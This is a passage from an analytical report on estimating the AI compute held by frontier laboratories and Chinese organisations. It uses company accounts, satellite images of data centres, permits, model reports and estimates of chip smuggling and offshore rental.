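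On the same call, Ashkenazi reported an operating loss of $5.8 billion for Alphabet-level activities in the second quarter, 38% more than the expense line's quarterly average in 2025. Alphabet's capital expenditure was growing much faster, from $91 billion in 2025 to an expected $195 to 205 billion in 2026. Depreciation spreads the cost of new chips and buildings over many years, so the difference in growth does not show that DeepMind's share was shrinking.

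Ashkenazi also said that Google would use more capacity from other companies while it built its own. Pichai said these deals help Google serve very large cloud customers in the meantime. The 110,000 GPUs that Google rents from SpaceX may therefore do little for DeepMind directly, although they could free some of Google's own chips.

### Meta's laboratory and its recommendation systems

Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so its calculation needs only one share, plus an allowance for rented chips:

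laboratory's compute = working fleet × laboratory's share + rented compute

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a fifth of it from AMD, and that 74% of the total, or about 1.72 million, was in operation. Meta Superintelligence Labs got 52% of the operating capacity, or 0.89 million H100e, and rented chips added 0.09 million. The full model's median estimate for the lab is 996,000 H100e, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

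Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the laboratory's share, which Epoch AI puts between 33% and 81%. The main other use of Meta's chips is running and training the recommendation systems behind its feeds and advertisements. The newer systems use the same Transformer design as language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. They support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Because a small improvement can pay for many chips, Meta has reason to keep giving these systems chips even while it tries to catch up in frontier AI.

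Two outside estimates suggest that Meta's computing power is split about evenly between its AI laboratory and its other uses. In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast said in passing that 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendation systems. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the laboratory, but the laboratory's share of the whole fleet also depends on how much it had before. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta's working fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100e that year, from 0.56 million. If the laboratory started with 45% of the old fleet and received half of the additions, it ended the year with 48% of the total. If it started with 10%, it ended with 37%. The second case deserves some weight because SemiAnalysis attributes surprisingly little of Meta's compute to the laboratory in 2024, though the laboratory did not yet exist under that name.

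Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business and not to generative AI. The laboratory could still have got half or more of the chips, because the core business also includes an undisclosed amount of spending that has nothing to do with AI. The following examples assume that all of Meta's non-AI spending belongs to the core business.

| AI's share of capital expenditure | Core business's share | Generative AI's share | Generative AI's part of AI spending |
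|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| 70% | 51% | 49% | 70% |
| 60% | 51% | 49% | 82% |
| 90% | 75% | 25% | 28% |

In all four cases most of the money goes to the core business, yet generative AI gets between 28% and 82% of the AI spending. Meta's statement also does not set an absolute limit on the laboratory's compute. Half of Meta's $72 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 would have paid for more than 1.1 million H100e, at the cost per H100e of a GB200 data centre. Meta made the statement before it began its expensive recruitment drive for the laboratory, so its plans may have changed during the year.

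Rented chips made little difference for Meta in 2025. Its reported deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, add up to about $7 to 8 billion a year, but most of the capacity was probably not yet available in December. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, that each provided more than 10% of its $2 billion of revenue. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI allows a 25% chance that Meta was renting nothing at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that Meta was spending $1.06 billion a year, enough to rent about 90,000 H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour. It assigns all of these to the laboratory.

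### How much depends on the assumed shares

Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI first with 1.74 million H100e, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs with 1.00 million and SpaceXAI with 0.62 million. The next table shows the results of changing one share at a time while keeping every other input at its median.

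| Share that changes | Value | Laboratory's compute, H100e | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's part of Google's internal use | 40% | 1.28 million | Second |
| | 57% | 1.57 million | Second |
| | 67% | 1.74 million | Level with OpenAI |
| | 81% | 1.98 million | First |
| Meta laboratory's share of Meta's working fleet | 33% | 0.66 million | Fourth |
| | 52% | 0.98 million | Fourth |
| | 64% | 1.19 million | Level with Anthropic |
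| | 81% | 1.48 million | Third |

DeepMind would overtake OpenAI if its share of internal use were ten percentage points higher. That is well within the uncertainty, and both Alphabet's accounts and SemiAnalysis suggest a higher share. A shorter deployment lag could also change the order. The two laboratories would be level if 76% of Google's chips were in operation instead of 69%, and with a lag of half a quarter, DeepMind would have had about 2 million H100e. Ashkenazi said in March that Google tries to time its purchases so that chips don't wait for months in a warehouse, so the lag may be short. OpenAI's narrow lead in the medians is therefore very weak evidence that it had the most compute.

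Meta's position relative to OpenAI is much clearer. Meta's laboratory would have needed about 96% of the company's working fleet to match OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, leaving almost nothing for the systems that generate Meta's revenue.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 are weaker still. They are 420,000 H100e for DeepMind (interval 214,000 to 775,000) and 248,000 for Meta's laboratory (interval 124,000 to 480,000). Google had not said how it divided its compute that year, so Epoch AI took the share from its own 2025 model and widened the range, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". The medians imply that both laboratories' compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. Most of that growth comes from the parent companies' chip purchases, because the assumed shares rise only from 44% to 46% at Google and from 45% to 52% at Meta. If either company moved a large part of its existing fleet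 to its laboratory during the year, these estimates would not reflect it.

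## Evidence about single clusters: satellite images, permits and model reports

SpaceXAI is easier to measure than Google DeepMind or Meta's laboratory, because in 2025 almost all the chips it used were at two sites near Memphis. Outsiders can photograph such sites from space, count their cooling fans and generators, and read their permits. Epoch AI has done this for 96 data centres, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46% of the world's operational AI compute on December 3, 2026, with an interval of 30 to 79%. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a share of 26% for the end of March.

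### Measuring a site from outside

The first step is to find the site. Epoch AI learns of most data centres from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media. If it knows only the county, it searches satellite images for recently cleared land. It found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, and confirmed them by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

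Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, so they are good for dating land clearing and new roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less show how many fans each cooling unit has. This matters because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to match the power of the machines inside. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. The calculation is then:

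IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat:

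144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

Most estimates are less accurate than this one. Based on product specifications, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were 77% to 118% of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these same cases after finding larger errors, so the range does not show how well the model works on new sites. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of the database's IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 500 megawatts means a range of 357 to 700 megawatts.

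Errors can be much larger if the analyst mistakes one kind of cooling for another. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the counts harder for others to repeat.

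Permits help where satellite images are unclear. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists their number and capacity. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but increasingly, the backup capacity at the largest AI data centres is well below peak load. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Permits and applications show what a company is allowed or intends to do, which can differ from what it does. For example, CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that an environmental group found 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where xAI had permission to use 15.

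The last step is to divide the site's power by the watts per chip to estimate the number of chips. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI assumes the site received whatever its owner was buying one quarter earlier. A wrong guess can change the estimate a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on November 6, 2026 its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Almost all of the change came from a revised view of which chips the site contained.

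This step uses Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership. Epoch's estimate for xAI comes from the Colossus sites, so a match between the two datasets for xAI would not confirm either one.

### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux building in 2024. Images could not show a new building going up, so the chip counts come mainly from public statements by Elon Musk, xAI's founder. At Colossus 2 the evidence is different. SpaceX, which now owns both sites, gave the number of chips in each phase in its S-1, and the images show roughly when each phase could have started.

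| Start of operation | Site | Chips added | Total at both sites, H100e | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 Hoppers | 100,000 | Company statements |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 Hoppers | 200,000 | Company statements |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 | Company statements |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s | 554,000 | Images and posts by Musk |
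| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300s | 832,000 | Images |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | at least 220,000 GB300s | 1.39 million | Images |

The total for the end of 2025 comes from 200,000 Hoppers and 140,000 GB200s:

200,000 × 1.00 + 140,000 × 2.53 ≈ 554,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* shows the site's compute falling temporarily in the autumn of 2025. By September, xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers before the new cooling towers were finished, and a third substation was not yet connected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, although the chips were presumably still in the building. It restored the higher figure from November 7 because the substation was due to start supplying power that autumn. The first image to show the substation connected dates from February 2026. If the connection was late, about 67,000 H100e may have been idle at the end of the year.

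*xAI's Colossus 2*, a SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), gives similar numbers for Colossus 1: roughly 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 GB200s, with about 300 megawatts. These figures may come from the same company statements, so the agreement is weak evidence. The site's power supply provides a more independent check. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found 12 gas turbines of about 16.5 megawatts each in satellite images. Together with 300 megawatts from the grid, they gave the site about 500 megawatts. That was enough for Epoch AI's estimate of 340 megawatts of IT power, which would require about 476 megawatts for the whole facility if cooling and losses add 40%.

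For the first phase of Colossus 2, SpaceX's S-1 lists about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power". That is 1,909 watts per GPU, close to what Nvidia's specifications give for the servers alone. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* therefore adds 14% for the rest of the computing equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts of IT power. An image from September 8, 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi were not fully connected. They appeared to be connected in an image from October 19, so Epoch AI uses that date as the start of the first phase.

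The S-1 does not give the second phase's start date. An array of large cooling fans for that phase was almost complete in January 2026 and finished in April. Epoch AI concludes that the second 110,000 chips were running by April 6. The fans show when the site could cool more chips, but the chips could have started some weeks later, or earlier with temporary cooling.

Images have also helped check announcements. After Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, Epoch AI's researchers published an image showing only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. In its S-1, SpaceX later put the combined power of Colossus 1 and 2 at about 1.0 gigawatt, which supports the researchers' finding.

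Even that figure is hard to match with the images. Epoch AI's estimates for early April add up to 830 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,160 megawatts with cooling and losses. SpaceX may have counted some of the cooling, or Epoch AI may have dated some of the chips too late.

A planned number of GPUs can also be mistaken for an actual count. Cleanview lists about 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, the number xAI had advertised for the site. Epoch AI's figures were 220,000 in April and 440,000 in June.

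### SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025

Colossus accounted for most of the compute SpaceXAI used, but the company also rented some. In 2024 it trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and it probably kept renting them, since large cloud contracts often last several years. SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that its AI business spent about $1.85 billion more on "infrastructure and cloud computing" in 2025 than in 2024. That category includes both rent and the cost of running its own sites. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $1 billion to $2 billion a year on rent, enough for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour. Its median estimate for rented compute and smaller sites together is 61,000 H100e.

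Adding this to Colossus gives 615,000 H100e. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, which replaces the 0.62 million in an earlier article. The estimate is higher than 615,000 because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of the second phase of Colossus 2 was already running on December 31. If the whole second phase had been running, the total would have been about 893,000. That seems unlikely, mainly because the image from January 13 shows the cooling array still unfinished.

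The top of this interval is 1.3 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's laboratory. The interval for SpaceXAI is narrower because the company kept most of its chips at two known sites and nobody else used them. SpaceX has rented out part of Colossus since May 2026, so images of the sites no longer show how much computing power SpaceXAI can use.

### Sites where the owner and the user differ

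At Project Rainier and Stargate Abilene, outsiders must establish who uses the chips as well as how many there are.

| Site | Chip owner | User | H100e at the end of 2025 | Evidence for the number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | xAI | xAI | 276,000 | Company statements |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | xAI | 278,000 | S-1 |
| New Carlisle (Project Rainier) | Amazon | Anthropic | 471,000 | An Amazon executive's statement and images |
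| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 255,000 | Figures from the builder |

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest part of Project Rainier. Like many of Amazon's data centres, it uses outside air for cooling and has no large cooling units, so the cooling model does not work. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the buildings by their roofs and generators instead. It assumes the first seven were running in June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. In October the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with seven buildings running.

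But the time from roof to operation varies. Building 11 had its roof by May 10, 2025, so a five-month rule would have put it in operation by October 10. Going by the executive's figure, it seems not to have been running a week later. Epoch AI counts buildings 8 to 11 only from December 23, by which time their generators also looked complete. These four buildings hold 171,000 H100e, more than a third of the site's total at the end of the year, and Epoch AI inferred their start date from their outward appearance.

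Press reports can make a site seem more complete than it is. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the campus as fully operational in October 2025, but Epoch AI counted seven of about 30 planned buildings running at that time.

Epoch AI infers that Anthropic uses these chips from widespread reports that Amazon built the campus for it, as no image shows this. It also presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the largest. The inference is weaker for an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, which at least one industry analyst says is also for Anthropic. Counting both sites, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium compute at the end of 2025. The figure would be about 470,000 without the Mississippi site.

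The user of Stargate Abilene is much better documented. OpenAI has said that it works with Oracle on the site and that Oracle obtains and operates the computers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Crusoe, which builds the data centre, disclosed that each of the eight buildings would hold 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI had six sources for each building's power, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147 megawatts in total, of which 103 megawatts is IT power.

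Epoch AI once checked CoreWeave's fleet using an oddly low ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt, which probably came from confusing facility power with IT power. A building with 127,000 H100e has 864 per megawatt of facility power but 1,233 per megawatt of IT power, and the higher ratio is about what one would expect from Blackwells.

It has been harder to tell when each building started operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, listed four buildings as operational, with about 500,000 H100e. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, which is the IT power of two buildings. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a March image, but with fewer parked cars than the first two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now estimates that they started operating around May 23, so the published figure was probably twice the true one for about a month.

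The start date of Building 2 also affects Epoch AI's check of its estimate of Oracle's chip purchases. Epoch AI now puts the start in December 2025, partly because a state filing gave that month for completion of the interior work. If that is right, Abilene had only 127,000 H100e in September, not the 250,000 assumed in the check.

By September 2026 the evidence was firmer. Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts in total, or exactly 103 per building. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started around November 1, which would bring the site to 1.02 million H100e, but it again based that date on how long earlier buildings took.

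### A dataset of 500 supercomputers

Measuring a site this closely takes a lot of work. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, covered many more sites in less detail. They searched the web for announcements in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, and checked the candidates by hand. They also took entries from existing lists, such as the Top500 supercomputer ranking. They included a system if it was on one campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system at the time.

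This produced 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 older ones. Pilz and colleagues had 470 left after removing planned systems, possible duplicates and doubtful cases. They calculated most growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when those systems began operating.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power (16-bit) | 2.5× |
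| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Computing power per chip | 1.6× |
| Power requirement | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Computing power, company systems only | 2.7× |
| Computing power, government and university systems only | 1.9× |

More recent data suggest faster growth. *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the compute of the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. That trend runs from August 2024 to April 2028, so about half of it is based on plans.

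Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The United States had about 75% of the total in March 2025 and China about 15%. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their sample covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The sample also depends on who chose to announce a machine. Pilz and colleagues compared their count of Nvidia chips with public estimates for several companies.

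| Company | Public estimate | Found in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | none | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | none | 0% |

In this dataset, Meta has 19 times as many of these chips as Google, but the public estimates give it about twice as many. The dataset also covers less than 4% of Google's own TPUs. Google and Amazon have little reason to publicise machines they use themselves, while Nvidia and AMD want to advertise their customers' projects. Pilz and colleagues therefore do not compare individual companies.

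The finding that ownership has shifted from public to private is more reliable, because the dataset probably understates the shift. Governments tend to announce their supercomputers, so the dataset probably includes a larger share of public capacity than of companies' capacity. If it covered 50% of public capacity and 15% of companies' capacity, correcting for that would raise companies' share of their combined total in 2025 from 84% to 95%. The growth rates depend mainly on the largest systems, which companies are more likely to announce, but a few unannounced Google clusters could still change them.

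### Model reports

Developers sometimes state in a technical report how many chips they used to train a model, which gives a minimum for the compute they had at the time. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. By the end of that year it owned more than 700,000 H100e, over 40 times as many. Meta had also announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s and built one of 100,000. Even its later Behemoth model used only 32,000. Most of the remaining chips served other purposes, such as recommendation systems, but an outsider could not have learned of them from the Llama report alone.

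DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, according to the model's technical report. Pilz and colleagues think the company probably also had about 30,000 H20s, a slower Nvidia chip made for China. Each H20 has a seventh of an H100's speed, so together they would add roughly 4,300 H100e, twice the compute of the cluster in the report. The V3 figure is therefore poor evidence of DeepSeek's total compute, though it is good evidence of how much one training run needed.

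If a report gives the amount of computation and the length of the run but no chip count, one can estimate the number of chips:

chips = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training)

For example, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations that lasts 70 days needs about 16,700 H100s, if each chip averages 40% of its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The same run over 140 days needs half as many.

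Pilz and colleagues used a similar calculation to compare training runs with the machines available. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the computing power that the largest reported training runs required. So even the largest training runs usually used a small part of the chips that the best-equipped companies had.

The chips described in a model report may also belong to another company. Oracle, for example, owned the chips used to train Grok 2. Some developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have spread a single training run over several campuses, which makes it harder to match a model with a site. Pilz and colleagues found a likely supercomputer for about half of the 25 largest training runs, but official confirmation for only a third.

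Many developers disclose nothing about their hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues searched each model's description, its code and any linked paper for the names of chips or of software that runs only on certain chips, and used a language model to judge unclear cases. They found no public sign of the chips used to train more than 40% of the models. Among the rest, Nvidia's chips were by far the most common, with signs of them in 1,581 models.

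The true rate of disclosure may be lower, because a mention of Nvidia's software can refer to running a model rather than training it, or higher, because the search missed some announcements in Chinese. Popular downloads include many small models, so the percentage may not hold for frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their main models private, do not disclose which chips trained which model or how they divide the work between suppliers.

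The 40% figure understates the problem for anyone estimating holdings, because Ríos and colleagues checked only whether developers named the type of chip. A developer that mentions H100s in a model's description counts as having disclosed its hardware, even if it doesn't say whether it used eight or 16,000.

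## Chinese organisations, smuggled chips and offshore rental

Outsiders know much less about compute in China than in the United States. Few Chinese companies publish accounts that separate AI compute from other spending, and US export controls give anyone with a banned chip a reason to keep quiet. Many purchases also go through server makers, brokers or small Asian cloud companies, so even the seller may not know who ends up with the chips. Chinese companies can buy chips legally from foreign designers, buy smuggled or Chinese ones, or rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out the rented chips.

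### Official purchases from Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips through official channels from 2022 to the end of 2025. The export controls made these chips easier to count because Nvidia designed less capable models to comply, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20, and sold them almost only in China.

The H20 is the best documented of the chips China has imported. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), before the United States began to require licences for them in April 2025. Since an H20 has about a seventh of an H100's speed, that is about 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 per H100e, while Nvidia's other customers paid about $25,000 for a Hopper. Converting the $18 billion at the Hopper price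 would give 720,000 H100e, more than three times the reported figure.

Nvidia has not published sales of the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI inferred them from Nvidia's total sales to Chinese customers while those models were available. Epoch also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the controls began in October 2022. These older models account for the other 180,000 H100e.

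### The H200 licences of 2026

According to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire), the Trump administration announced on December 8, 2025 that it would allow sales to China of the H200, the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

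The United States licensed far more Nvidia H200 chips for sale to China than were delivered. In July a BIS official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, though the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) attributes the difference to Beijing, which wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers.

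Many of the chips apparently stopped in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who put the stockpile there at about 600,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this would be about 600,000 H100e, one and a half times China's official Nvidia purchases through 2025.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25. At $25,000 each, that pays for 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Sales in earlier quarters can hardly explain the gap, because so few chips had arrived by mid-July. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of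 the stockpile as sold, or the two sources overstated its size.

A count of China's owned compute would thus add about 96,000 H100e for that quarter, but the compute in use rose by much less. Hong Kong cannot supply enough power for the chips that must stay there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Kress also said on November 17 that Nvidia had stopped the shipments, but did not say why or whether they would resume.

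### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one based on chips that disappeared from legal supply chains and the other on the black market inside China.

The first estimate starts from a list of 12 alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this computing power. In the larger one, with about 141,000 H100e, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment states that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered were diverted there. Epoch AI takes "most" to mean at least half, so its estimate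 ranges from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's data centres found the equivalent of only 86,000. The missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, come to about 111,000 H100e. They could have been in storage or on their way to a site, so Epoch AI also allows that none of them may have gone to China. An inventory can also miss smuggled chips. Allen, in written testimony to a US House committee, cites an investigation that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto others before an inspection.

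Epoch AI then corrects for false reports, for chips that never arrived and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × accuracy of reports × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reports is 80%, and for detection about 25%. It treats arrival separately for each case, but an average of 60% roughly reproduces its result:

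282,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 540,000 H100e

The published median for this method is 530,000. It depends most on the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists have found. A rate of 10% would give 1.35 million, and a rate of 80% would give 170,000. Epoch AI bases its 25% rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is a loose analogy. It also gives the range as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note.

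The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times counted nearly 100 a month later. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024 and that a typical one sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

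Averaging the two methods produces a narrower interval than either has alone. The narrower interval would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but both methods rely on press investigations, some of which describe the same chips.

The agreement with earlier work is not very reassuring, because the estimates share a source. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with a total stock of perhaps 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI took much of its black-market model from that paper, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, used the paper's figure for 2024 as a starting point.

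| Smuggled H100e | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

For 2024, Epoch AI counts 24% more chips than Grunewald and Fist but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that more of the chips were Hoppers and fewer were older A100s. It also assumes more Blackwells in 2025 than ChinaTalk does.

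Nvidia has disputed that smuggling takes place, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. The Supermicro indictment dates some of the diverted servers to that same month, which makes this position hard to maintain, though most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list remain unproven in court. The estimate also stops at the end of 2025. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, compared with the $4.6 billion of hardware corresponding to the 136,000 GPUs. Nobody has shown publicly how much of the difference was delivered, or where.

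### Huawei's output

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while China legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs, according to Epoch AI. At 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100 each, the Ascends provide as much computing power as 56,000 to 80,000 H100s. If all the Nvidia GPUs were H20s, they would provide about 150,000 H100 equivalents, which is two to three times as much computing power from five times as many chips.

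It is uncertain how many chips Huawei has made since. SemiAnalysis attributes much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to a stock of dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) made by TSMC. It expected this stock to run out, but thought the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would by then have enough capacity to replace it. It forecast that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity. Capacity limits production but does not show how many working chips are made. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which may be wrong.

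Epoch AI's other figures give a rough total for Huawei. Epoch AI describes 300,000 H100e as about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 1.2 million. Subtracting the 400,000 from Nvidia leaves about 800,000, presumably most of it Huawei's. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings China's total to nearly 1.9 million H100e, slightly more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone was using.

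### Offshore rental

That comparison leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed such rentals. Oracle counts ByteDance among its cloud customers and reportedly serves its Chinese clients from data centres outside China. Megaspeed rents out computing power to Chinese companies from Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Its chips may fall into both the smuggling and rental channels, since the missing 50,000 may have been smuggled, while the other 86,000 were available for rent. If both groups had the same mix of models, the 86,000 provided about 190,000 H100e.

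Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. An export lawyer told the outlet that the training may have happened abroad. Even if the signs are real, they do not show whether the chips were rented or smuggled.

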